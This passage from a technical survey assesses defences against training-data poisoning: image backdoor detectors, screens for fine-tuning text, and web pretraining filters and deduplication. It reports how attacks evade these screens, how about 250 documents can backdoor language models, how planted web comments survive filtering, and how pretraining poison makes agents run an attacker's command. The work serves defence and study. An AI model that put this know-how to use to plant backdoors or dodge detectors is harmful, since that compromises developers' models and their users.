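where pₙⱼ is the predicted probability of class j for blend n. A blend that the model divides equally among four types of sign contributes 2 bits. One that it classifies as "speed limit" with 99% probability, and as a stop sign with 1%, contributes about 0.08 bits. The developer flags inputs whose average is below a threshold.

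STRIP needs the trained model and a held-out set of clean images, but no estimate of the poison rate. A developer could also run it on the training images if they contain the trigger. In label-only poisoning, the training images do not contain the trigger, so STRIP would have nothing to detect until someone used the trigger on the road.

### When poison and good data do not separate

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in the network's features. This assumption is plausible for dirty-label poison. The network has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, so a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign is likely to keep some features of a stop sign.

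*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on clean-label poison, meaning poisoned images that are correctly labelled. The trigger was not visible in these images. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the detector flagged 135. In most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it caught almost half, even though it only had to search the target class. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones on average.

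Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, computed a separate faint trigger for each image, designed to move the image towards the target class. With 1% dirty-label poison, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 85.5% of German traffic signs. The scores from STRIP and spectral signatures overlapped so much that neither detector could separate triggered images from clean ones. The team reports the same result for 10% clean-label poison, but shows plots instead of recall figures.

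Huang and colleagues' spectral test differed from the original method because they calculated the main direction from clean images. That leaves out the variance the poison adds, which the method is supposed to find. Unusually, the triggers also often fooled networks with no backdoor. They worked 75.5% of the time on one clean network, so a detector may have had little to find that was specific to the backdoor.

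Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found a way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade activation clustering. Chen and colleagues had written in 2018 that they saw no obvious way to do this. Activation clustering depends on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the model's internal representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that this holds for a diverse set of existing attacks, which explains the good early results, and then designed attacks that violate it.

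These attacks weaken the link between trigger and label during training, so the network is less likely to represent the poisoned images as a separate group. The triggers also vary between training images, and the attacker can use a stronger one at test time. Attack success stayed high, while detectors that rely on this separation performed poorly. The attacker only has to choose the poisoned samples differently and needs no access to the developer's network.

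### Two comparisons under common conditions

*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures against the same attacks on CIFAR-10. The poison rate was 10%, though in the clean-label test it was apparently 10% of one class. The last column for each detector shows attack success after retraining.

| Attack | Clustering: recall | False positives | Attack success | Spectral: recall | False positives | Attack success |
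|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 48.7% | 48.8% | 99.6% | 80.3% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| Faint blended pattern | 48.1% | 48.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 2.4% | 57.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 48.9% | 48.5% | 91.8% | 47.7% | 7.9% | 87.6% |
| Clean-label | 48.2% | 49.1% | 11.4% | 85.2% | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| Average of eight attacks | 48.5% | 48.7% | 86.3% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 78.8% |

High recall did not guarantee a safe model. Spectral signatures caught 80% of the visible-patch poison, but the nearly 1,000 poisoned images that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 98% of the time. Even with 98% recall on the blended pattern, the attack succeeded 57% of the time.

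Activation clustering flagged poisoned and clean images at the same rate, which is no better than guessing. The set-up may be partly responsible, because when 5,000 poisoned images all have one label in CIFAR-10, they make up about half of that class, and both detectors assume that poison is a minority. The high false-positive rate also suggests that the test deleted one cluster from every class, without the reclassification step that Chen and colleagues recommend. A developer who installs a ready-made version of the method could easily get the same result.

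Zhou and colleagues did much better with their own method, which adds noise to each image and restores it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. If the suspect network's prediction changes during this process, the image may have contained a trigger. Average recall was 97.9% with 1.3% false positives, and attack success fell to 1.5%. But when they trained the generator on data containing the same visible patch, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

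Han and colleagues also tested clean-label backdoors, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The table shows attack success after each defence.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, visible patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended pattern | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
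| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |

Narcissus optimises its trigger, while Wicked Oddities uses ordinary triggers but carefully selects which images to poison. This selection alone made activation clustering useless. Across the three Wicked Oddities attacks, attack success was lowest with FLARE, which combines unusual activations from all the network's layers. However, FLARE deleted so much data that clean accuracy fell to 46–55%, whereas it stayed above 92% with SAGE.

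In both comparisons, the researchers tested their own method against older ones, so the rankings may favour the new methods. The older detectors' failures are still hard to dismiss, because two teams observed them under different attacks and poison rates.

### Help from a public image model

Newer methods rely less on the suspect network. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on the suspect data.

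Each image gets two loss scores, one from CLIP and the other from the suspect network after five passes through the data. A high CLIP loss suggests a wrong label, and a low network loss suggests a trigger. The method flags the 10% of images with the highest CLIP loss and the 10% with the lowest network loss.

The method keeps the flagged images and uses them to train the suspect network further, so that the network unlearns their labels and moves towards CLIP's predictions. Images that look clean on both scores preserve the network's accuracy during this training. Xu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data, using both scores together and each score alone.

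| Type of poison | No defence | CLIP score only | Network score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, fixed trigger | 96.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Dirty-label, varying trigger | 97.1% | 4.7% | 57.7% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label | 96.1% | 46.4% | 1.3% | below 0.1% |
| Label-only | 99.6% | 3.6% | 38.7% | 0.3% |

The scores complement each other well. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the average attack success rate after the CLIP-guided defence was 1.0%, and the highest was 4.6%, for a clean-label attack. Eight other defences left average rates of 20% to 46% in the same set-up. These figures measure detection and repair together, so they do not show how much of the poison the method flagged.

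Xu and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the two scores, including a version of the varying triggers from Qi and colleagues. None succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. But the method failed on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly and one attack that used wrong labels still succeeded 100% of the time.

CLIP's accuracy on German traffic signs was also only 32.6%, but the defence reduced average attack success to between 0% and 2.8%, depending on the type of poison. Under clean-label attacks, accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.4% to 94.7%. A carmaker might not accept that loss, especially if the dataset turned out to be clean.

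### SAGE and verified examples

SAGE uses neither the suspect network nor the labels of the unverified data. It trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset, so the poison cannot influence the features. It then compares each image with the small set of verified examples:

g(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the similarity between image x and verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest examples count. SAGE deletes the image if g(x) is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned examples is 0.9, g(x) is 0.67 and SAGE deletes it, but at 0.8, g(x) is 0.42 and SAGE keeps it.

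In the other CIFAR-10 tests with poison aimed at a single target image, SAGE found at least as much of the poison as in the gradient-matching test. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were good. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisoned images, although attack success fell from 30% to 10%. An attacker could try to make the poisoned images less alike, so that two verified ones no longer represent the rest. Han and colleagues mention this weakness but haven't tested it.

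The hard part of using SAGE is finding the two poisoned examples it needs. If 50 of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs are poisoned, experts would have to inspect about 2,000 on average to find two, even if they recognised every one. If they missed 86%, as the professional annotators did, they would have to inspect about 14,000. SAGE therefore makes more sense after an incident, when investigators already have confirmed examples, than as a first check.

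### Could any of these be a routine dataset check?

A data-quality process normally has samples, labels and metadata, and it finishes before training. Most of these detectors need something more.

| Method | Model | Trusted or verified data | Assumption about the amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Trained on the suspect data | None | An upper limit |
| Activation clustering | Trained on the suspect data | None | Less than half of a class |
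| SPECTRE | Trained on the suspect data | None | An upper limit |
| STRIP | The model in use | Held-out clean images | None |
| CLIP-guided separation | Trained on the suspect data, plus CLIP | None | Fixed 10% thresholds |
| SAGE | Separate feature extractor | Clean and poisoned examples | None |

The need for a trained model is the easiest to meet, because the carmaker will train one anyway. It could run activation clustering after the first training run, then apply exclusionary reclassification to the classes that look suspicious. This takes far less computation than the datamodel detector, which used 100,000 networks. In Xu's experiment, ordinary training took about 17 minutes, splitting the data took one more minute, and the repair took another 98 seconds.

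The flags are harder to use because spectral signatures delete a fixed number of images and CLIP-guided separation flags a fixed share, whether or not the dataset is poisoned. In a dataset of 50,000 photographs, CLIP-guided separation flags between 5,000 and 10,000. If 50 of the 50,000 are poisoned, at most 1% of the flagged photographs are poisoned.

CLIP's score on its own comes closest to a routine check, since it needs no training on the suspect data and can be used to double-check every label. It would be useful against ordinary labelling mistakes as well as dirty-label and label-only poison, although the carmaker would first have to test how well CLIP recognises its signs. It is weak against clean-label poison, where the network's own loss was a better signal.

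None of these results shows that a detector would find 50 poisoned photographs in 50,000, a rate of 0.1%. The main tests used rates of 0.5% or more, at least five times as high. If the carmaker rehearsed by planting poisoned photographs, it would test the detector only on the kind of poison it had planted.

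## Experiments with screening fine-tuning text

Developers of language models also train on data from strangers, usually during fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use through further training. The data typically consist of instructions, each paired with a response for the model to learn. Suppose the carmaker wants an assistant that answers drivers' questions, and fine-tunes a public language model on 5,000 conversations contributed by its customers. Each response takes the place of a label, but most questions have many acceptable responses, so a reviewer can't check it against a single right answer.

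Developers can screen such text in several ways:

- An anomaly detector works much like the outlier filters for images, except that the numbers represent a text, often as an embedding that captures its meaning.
- A word-frequency comparison finds words that are much more common in the new dataset than in a reference dataset, and flags the examples that contain them.
- A quality judge is a language model that reads each example and decides whether it meets written criteria.

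### A crowdsourced dataset with 100 poisoned examples

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a quality judge on 5,040 benign mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed. Each detector flagged the 2% of examples with the highest scores, a cut-off that favours the detectors because it matches the poison rate.

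The study summarises each result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 if a screen flags all the poison and nothing else, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. The team ran each of the three detectors on the instructions, the responses and the two together. Five of these nine combinations found no poison. Running the CVDD detector on the responses alone gave the best result.

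| | CVDD on responses | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36.9% | 1.7% |
| Recall | 38.8% | 4.1% |
| F1 | 0.378 | 0.024 |
| Examples flagged | about 103 | about 235 |
| Poisoned examples among them | about 38 | about 4 |

The last two rows follow from the published rates if 98 poisoned examples remained after the team removed duplicates.

More than a third of the examples CVDD flagged in the responses were poisoned, about 20 times the rate in a random sample. That is useful if a reviewer reading them recognises the poison. But a developer wouldn't know in advance to run CVDD on the responses rather than the instructions, where it found nothing.

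Deleting the flagged examples would leave about 60 poisoned ones. In one of the models tested, 50 poisoned examples let an attacker recover 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. In another setting, 50 had no such effect. Furukawa and Oprea did not retrain any model on the filtered data, so the benefit of removing 38 poisoned examples is unknown.

The quality judge did slightly worse than chance. About 1.9% of the dataset was poisoned, but only 1.7% of the examples the judge rejected were. Its instructions covered relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards. The poisoned examples were relevant and harmless when read individually, so they mostly met these criteria. A quality classifier did reject every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025), but those texts were pretraining data, and the experimenters had not tried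 to make the poison inconspicuous.

### Screens that know about the attack

The judge may have failed only because nobody told it what to look for. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested this with poisoned datasets meant to make a model favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They measured attack success by asking the model 50 questions, such as what its favourite country was, and counting how often it named the target.

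The experiments tested two versions of the main screens. In the uninformed version, a language model read up to 1,000 examples, described any suspicious themes and then filtered the dataset for them. In the informed version, the language-model judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The informed word-frequency comparison used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. In a separate defence, another model paraphrased every response.

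The table shows the average attack success across four models and four subjects.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 53% |
| Judge, uninformed | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing of every response | 36% |

Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time. Random deletion is very unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so differences of about five percentage points may be due to chance. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, but most of the effect remained.

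The word-frequency comparison flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples, about the same share that its threshold allowed it to flag in ordinary text. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Even the informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

These screens were adequately built. Both uninformed versions caught every poisoned example in an older dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. The informed judge also caught all the poison in four other datasets.

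On one of the models, Draganov and colleagues also tried activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, an outlier detector. Attack success remained between 30% and 82%. They then trained a classifier on poisoned examples for the same four subjects, though a real developer would not have these examples. Filtering with it stopped the attack for one subject but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the others.

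In all these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the clustering and spectral methods had no poisoned minority to find. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned examples. A customer who contributed 100 of the carmaker's 5,000 conversations would probably achieve little with this attack, but a supplier who delivered all 5,000 could succeed.

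### Cases in which screening worked

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, had much better results by examining how each example would change the model. For every example, they calculated the gradient, which shows how training on that example would adjust the weights of the model's last layer. A gradient can be concentrated in one direction or spread over many. The method measures this with

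H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16,

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of the 16 strongest directions. H is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had higher values, and suggest that this is because they teach the ordinary task and the link to a trigger at the same time.

The researchers tested GradSentry against four backdoor attacks on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 settings, and attack success after training was 0%. Recall remained 100% when they varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%. On one dataset, however, only a little over half of the flagged examples were poisoned. The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with seven billion weights, so scoring the carmaker's 5,000 conversations would take a few minutes.

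The attacks were easy to detect in one respect, because every poisoned response contained the same invitation to click on a link. A search for repeated phrases might have found the poison. CUBE, an older clustering method, also reduced attack success to 0% in all 16 settings, although it deleted far more good examples. The result is good evidence that screening works against poison with a fixed output, but provides little evidence about poison whose responses vary.

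Other methods estimate each example's influence on the model's behaviour. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports precision above 88% and recall above 86% on data for training summarisation models, with 10% of the examples poisoned. In *f-INE* (2025), the 20% of examples ranked most influential included more than 60% of the instructions planted to bias a model against Joe Biden, compared with 44% for an earlier method. That test measured influence on the model's answers to questions about Biden, so a developer would first have to suspect that he was the target.

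Simpler scores did poorly. In a test described in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. Flagging inputs with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, caught 2.8% of the poison in one task at a 5% false-positive rate. Ranking by high loss gave an AUROC of 0.029 or lower in all three tasks, which means a poisoned example almost always had a lower loss than a clean one. Flagging low-loss examples instead, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, would have worked very well, but a developer would have to know which direction to use.

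### Patterns spread over many examples

A judge that checks one example at a time cannot detect too many examples of the same kind. Suppose 150 of the carmaker's genuine conversations recommend tyres, and 15 of those recommend brand A. An attacker adds 50 more that all recommend brand A. The tyres are good and the advice is polite and relevant, so any criterion that rejected the attacker's conversations would also reject the 15 genuine ones.

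Counting how often each tyre brand is recommended across the dataset can reveal the attack. Brand A now appears in 65 of 200 recommendations, when the carmaker would expect about 20, give or take four. But the carmaker can't tell from the count which 50 of the 65 conversations the attacker wrote, and a recent sale could have produced the same excess. The carmaker also has to think of checking tyre brands in particular, because 50 conversations barely change the dataset as a whole.

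The pattern may not involve any particular word. Suppose the carmaker has a score for how favourably a text treats some country, and poisoning raises a text's score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A poisoned example then scores higher than a clean one only 53% of the time, so the score is almost useless for judging a single example. If all 5,000 examples are poisoned, the dataset's average is about seven standard errors higher than expected, which is too much to be chance. If only 100 of the 5,000 are poisoned, the average rises by about 0.14 standard errors, which is too little to detect. Comparing whole datasets therefore helps most when the poison is widespread.

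Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a way to score training data using patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to character traits. The company's researchers used these patterns to predict which data would strengthen a trait. InfoQ (2025) reports that the method caught some examples that a language-model judge had missed. The research concerned unwanted traits in general, not deliberate poisoning, and a developer has to choose which traits to measure.

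The model's internal activity does not always reveal the pattern. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) studies datasets that make a model prefer a particular animal without mentioning that animal. Comparing the model's activity on 512 of these examples with its activity on 512 control examples revealed no sign of the animal. Gradients revealed part of the preference in some datasets but none of it in others.

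*SALVE*, which uses optimisation to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words, did better on similar data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that SALVE could name the animal whenever the dataset still changed the trained model's preference, even after experimenters had replaced some examples with unrelated data.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much an overview of the dataset helps. Their auditor, a language model, investigated each fine-tuning job and gave it a risk score. They tested it on five harmless jobs and eight attacks whose training examples passed content moderation individually. In one set-up, the auditor could view single examples and question the model before and after fine-tuning. In another, it also received a summary of the whole dataset, which other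 models made by summarising parts of it and combining the results.

With a 1% false-positive rate, the summary raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7%. The best set-up, which added a code tool and a safety test that the auditor could adapt to the suspected attack, reached 56.2%, but the same set-up without the code tool had a detection rate of only 4.2%. These figures are unstable because a 1% false-positive rate means just one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless jobs. With a 5% rate, the summary improved detection less, from 40.4% to 51.1%.

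The carmaker may have no clean conversations for comparison, but it does have the public model from before fine-tuning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and look for text that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to some task but in none of the original's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method detected stronger attacks more reliably. It raised few false alarms on clean models. It would probably reveal an assistant that recommended brand A in most of its answers about tyres, if the carmaker included tyre questions in the test. But the carmaker would have to train the assistant first, and would still not know which conversations to remove.

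## Measurements of web-data filters and deduplication

The carmaker can inspect the 5,000 conversations it uses for fine-tuning, but not the text from which the public model first learned. In that first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection gathered mostly from the web. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Nobody can read all the pretraining text, so developers rely on automatic filters built to remove junk.

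### From crawled pages to training text

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A typical pipeline has five steps, though the order varies:

1. Text extraction takes the readable text out of a page's code and discards menus and other standard elements.
2. Heuristic filters apply simple rules. They drop documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols or repeat themselves.
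3. Language filters keep documents that a classifier assigns to the wanted language.
4. Quality filters use another classifier to score how closely a document resembles text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles.
5. Deduplication removes extra copies.

In three papers, developers give practical reasons for these steps, none of which involves an attacker. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) places fast filters first to remove spam, malformed pages and toxic or very poor text before the steps that need more computation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) traces the repetition rule to the observation that very repetitive pages tend to contain little information. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) justifies deduplication with an earlier finding that it makes models reproduce memorised text ten times less often and shortens training.

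The filters remove most of the text they receive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes heuristic rules that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Much of the discarded text may be good. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the developers' curated web text on science, code and mathematics. Developers who want technical text therefore have a reason to loosen the rules.

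*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also finds pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, which is another argument for filtering less. But that finding is about low-quality text in general, so it is weak evidence about text someone wrote to teach a model a particular behaviour.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

The simplest form of deduplication calculates a checksum for each document's text and keeps one document per checksum. Changing a single comma changes the checksum, so developers often use a method called MinHash to find near-copies.

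MinHash treats a document as a set of overlapping word sequences. With sequences of two words, "Brand A tyres grip well on wet roads" contains seven. Replacing "wet" with "icy" changes two of them, so the two sentences share five sequences out of nine different ones. Their similarity is

J = (sequences in both) / (sequences in either) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

Comparing billions of documents this way would take too long, so MinHash gives each sequence an effectively random number, the same in every document, and stores only the lowest number in each document. Each of the nine sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, and five of them are in both sentences. The stored numbers therefore match with probability 5/9, which is J.

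The developer repeats this with different shuffles. Suppose there are 112, in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as near-copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

The method finds almost all pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 92% of pairs at 0.8, and only 5% at 0.5. The sentence "On a wet road nothing holds like brand A" makes much the same claim as the original, but the two share only one sequence out of 14, so the method has about a one in a hundred million chance of matching them.

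### Comments on other people's pages

Earlier work on poisoning web data concentrated on sources an attacker could identify in advance, such as Wikipedia or expired domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires no control over the page: comments under other people's articles. They call their analysis HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that planted text ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

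P(included) = P(page can carry the text) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters).

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in copies of pages with comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs, averaging about 38 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Olmo 3's training data.

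| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page shows comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The filters removed about 94% of the pages that reached them, but the poison was apparently not the reason. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and poisoned pages 5.5%, a difference the team considers insignificant. In another test, a language model revised planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the article above a comment probably affects the result more than the comment does.

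Advertising was not a viable way for an attacker to insert poisoned text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements; 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that fills the slots, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read.

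Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. This rewriting removed most artificial poison. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger word in 6.7%. But the false claim that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

### What HALFLIFE measured and what it inferred

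The figures for extraction and filtering are direct measurements on real archived pages. The evidence for the earlier step, posting the comments, is weaker. To avoid harming real sites, the team posted comments only on its own test copies of WordPress, so it did not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would delete. The 3.4% figure covers all pages that show comments, including those where a stranger cannot post. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. The page totals in the two counts do not agree, so the 23% is only a rough guide. If it is right, and the attacker doesn't create accounts, the 0.13% falls to about 0.03%.

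The team points out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of the finished collection. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that shows comments.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 186,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most of those pages have no comments. A real attacker could target only pages with comments, and would then need about 6,300 that stayed online until the crawler came. Both figures come from tests of a single pipeline, and other developers' filters could change them considerably.

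### The 250-document result

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

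The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged.

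With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, whereas the attack had failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results implies that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest. Other formulas might fit equally well, but in those too, the number of poisoned examples needed would have to depend only weakly on dataset size.

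The experiment doesn't show whether filters would catch the poisoned documents, because the team put them directly into the training data. Gibberish is also among the easiest poison to filter out. The 250-document figure is hard to apply to planted comments, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the comments in the HALFLIFE study were about 38 words long and appeared on pages about other topics. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

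### Why percentages mislead

Because the attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, the percentage of clean data is a poor measure of safety. If a developer shows that 260 billion tokens of training text are 99.99% free of poison, the remaining 0.01% is 26 million tokens. That is enough for about 15,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, 62 times as many as their attack needed.

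A filter's recall is more informative because it determines how many more poisoned documents the attacker has to get into the crawl. If a filter removes 90% of them, the attacker needs 2,500 in the crawl for 250 to remain, and if it removes 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. Someone who can post automatically could reach either number.

Precision is also a problem because poisoned documents are so rare. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them, and a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 260,000 good ones. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

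### Whether the poison outlasts later training

Users normally interact with a model after post-training, which could remove a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives post-training. They pre-trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots.

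Three of the four planted behaviours persisted. After a trigger, some models still produced gibberish up to 100% of the time, and most repeated their private instructions. Models also favoured certain products or false facts without a trigger. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

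Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor making models switch from English to German was less persistent. Further training on clean text weakened it slowly. Training on German questions with English answers weakened it much faster, and about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But those examples opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to oppose it. The team left open whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

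Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report much stronger persistence. They trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Poisoned documents again made up 0.1% of the tokens and trained the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. All later training used clean data. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts.

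| Model size | Trigger is an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger is a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt would be lower. Without the trigger, the models almost never gave the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

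The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system works. In one setting, prose documents achieved 92.7%, while documents that imitated conversations achieved 3.2%. Technical prose is harder to filter because it lacks the recognisable format of a conversation transcript. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

They also tried a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger. The finished model gave the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a rate 20 times higher had given 0.8%. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document attack that made a model produce gibberish. Those 500,000 tokens were barely enough to teach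 a specific command that had to last through post-training.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens with claims that one company was better than another. The poison raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and their largest model. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 in the one with 1.3 billion. When the claims had no question-and-answer labels, nothing remained in the largest model. These results do not contradict the finding that larger models are more vulnerable, because their models were smaller than most of the others here and they planted a general preference instead of a response to a trigger.

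The type of later training matters too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which does not study attacks, reports that pretraining text still affected a model's behaviour after post-training. Developers therefore cannot count on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data that the filters missed.

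### Deduplication as an accidental defence

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists deduplication among the defences against someone who can influence training data. Deduplication helps against an attacker who publishes the same document a thousand times. Because an attack's success depends so much on the number of poisoned documents, reducing those copies to one could stop it completely.

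Deduplication is less likely to remove a comment that is repeated under a thousand different articles. Suppose two 800-word pages share a 38-word comment. Measured by the five-word sequences they share, their similarity is about 0.02, far too low for MinHash to match them. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their pipeline, it made no difference to whether the poisoned text survived.

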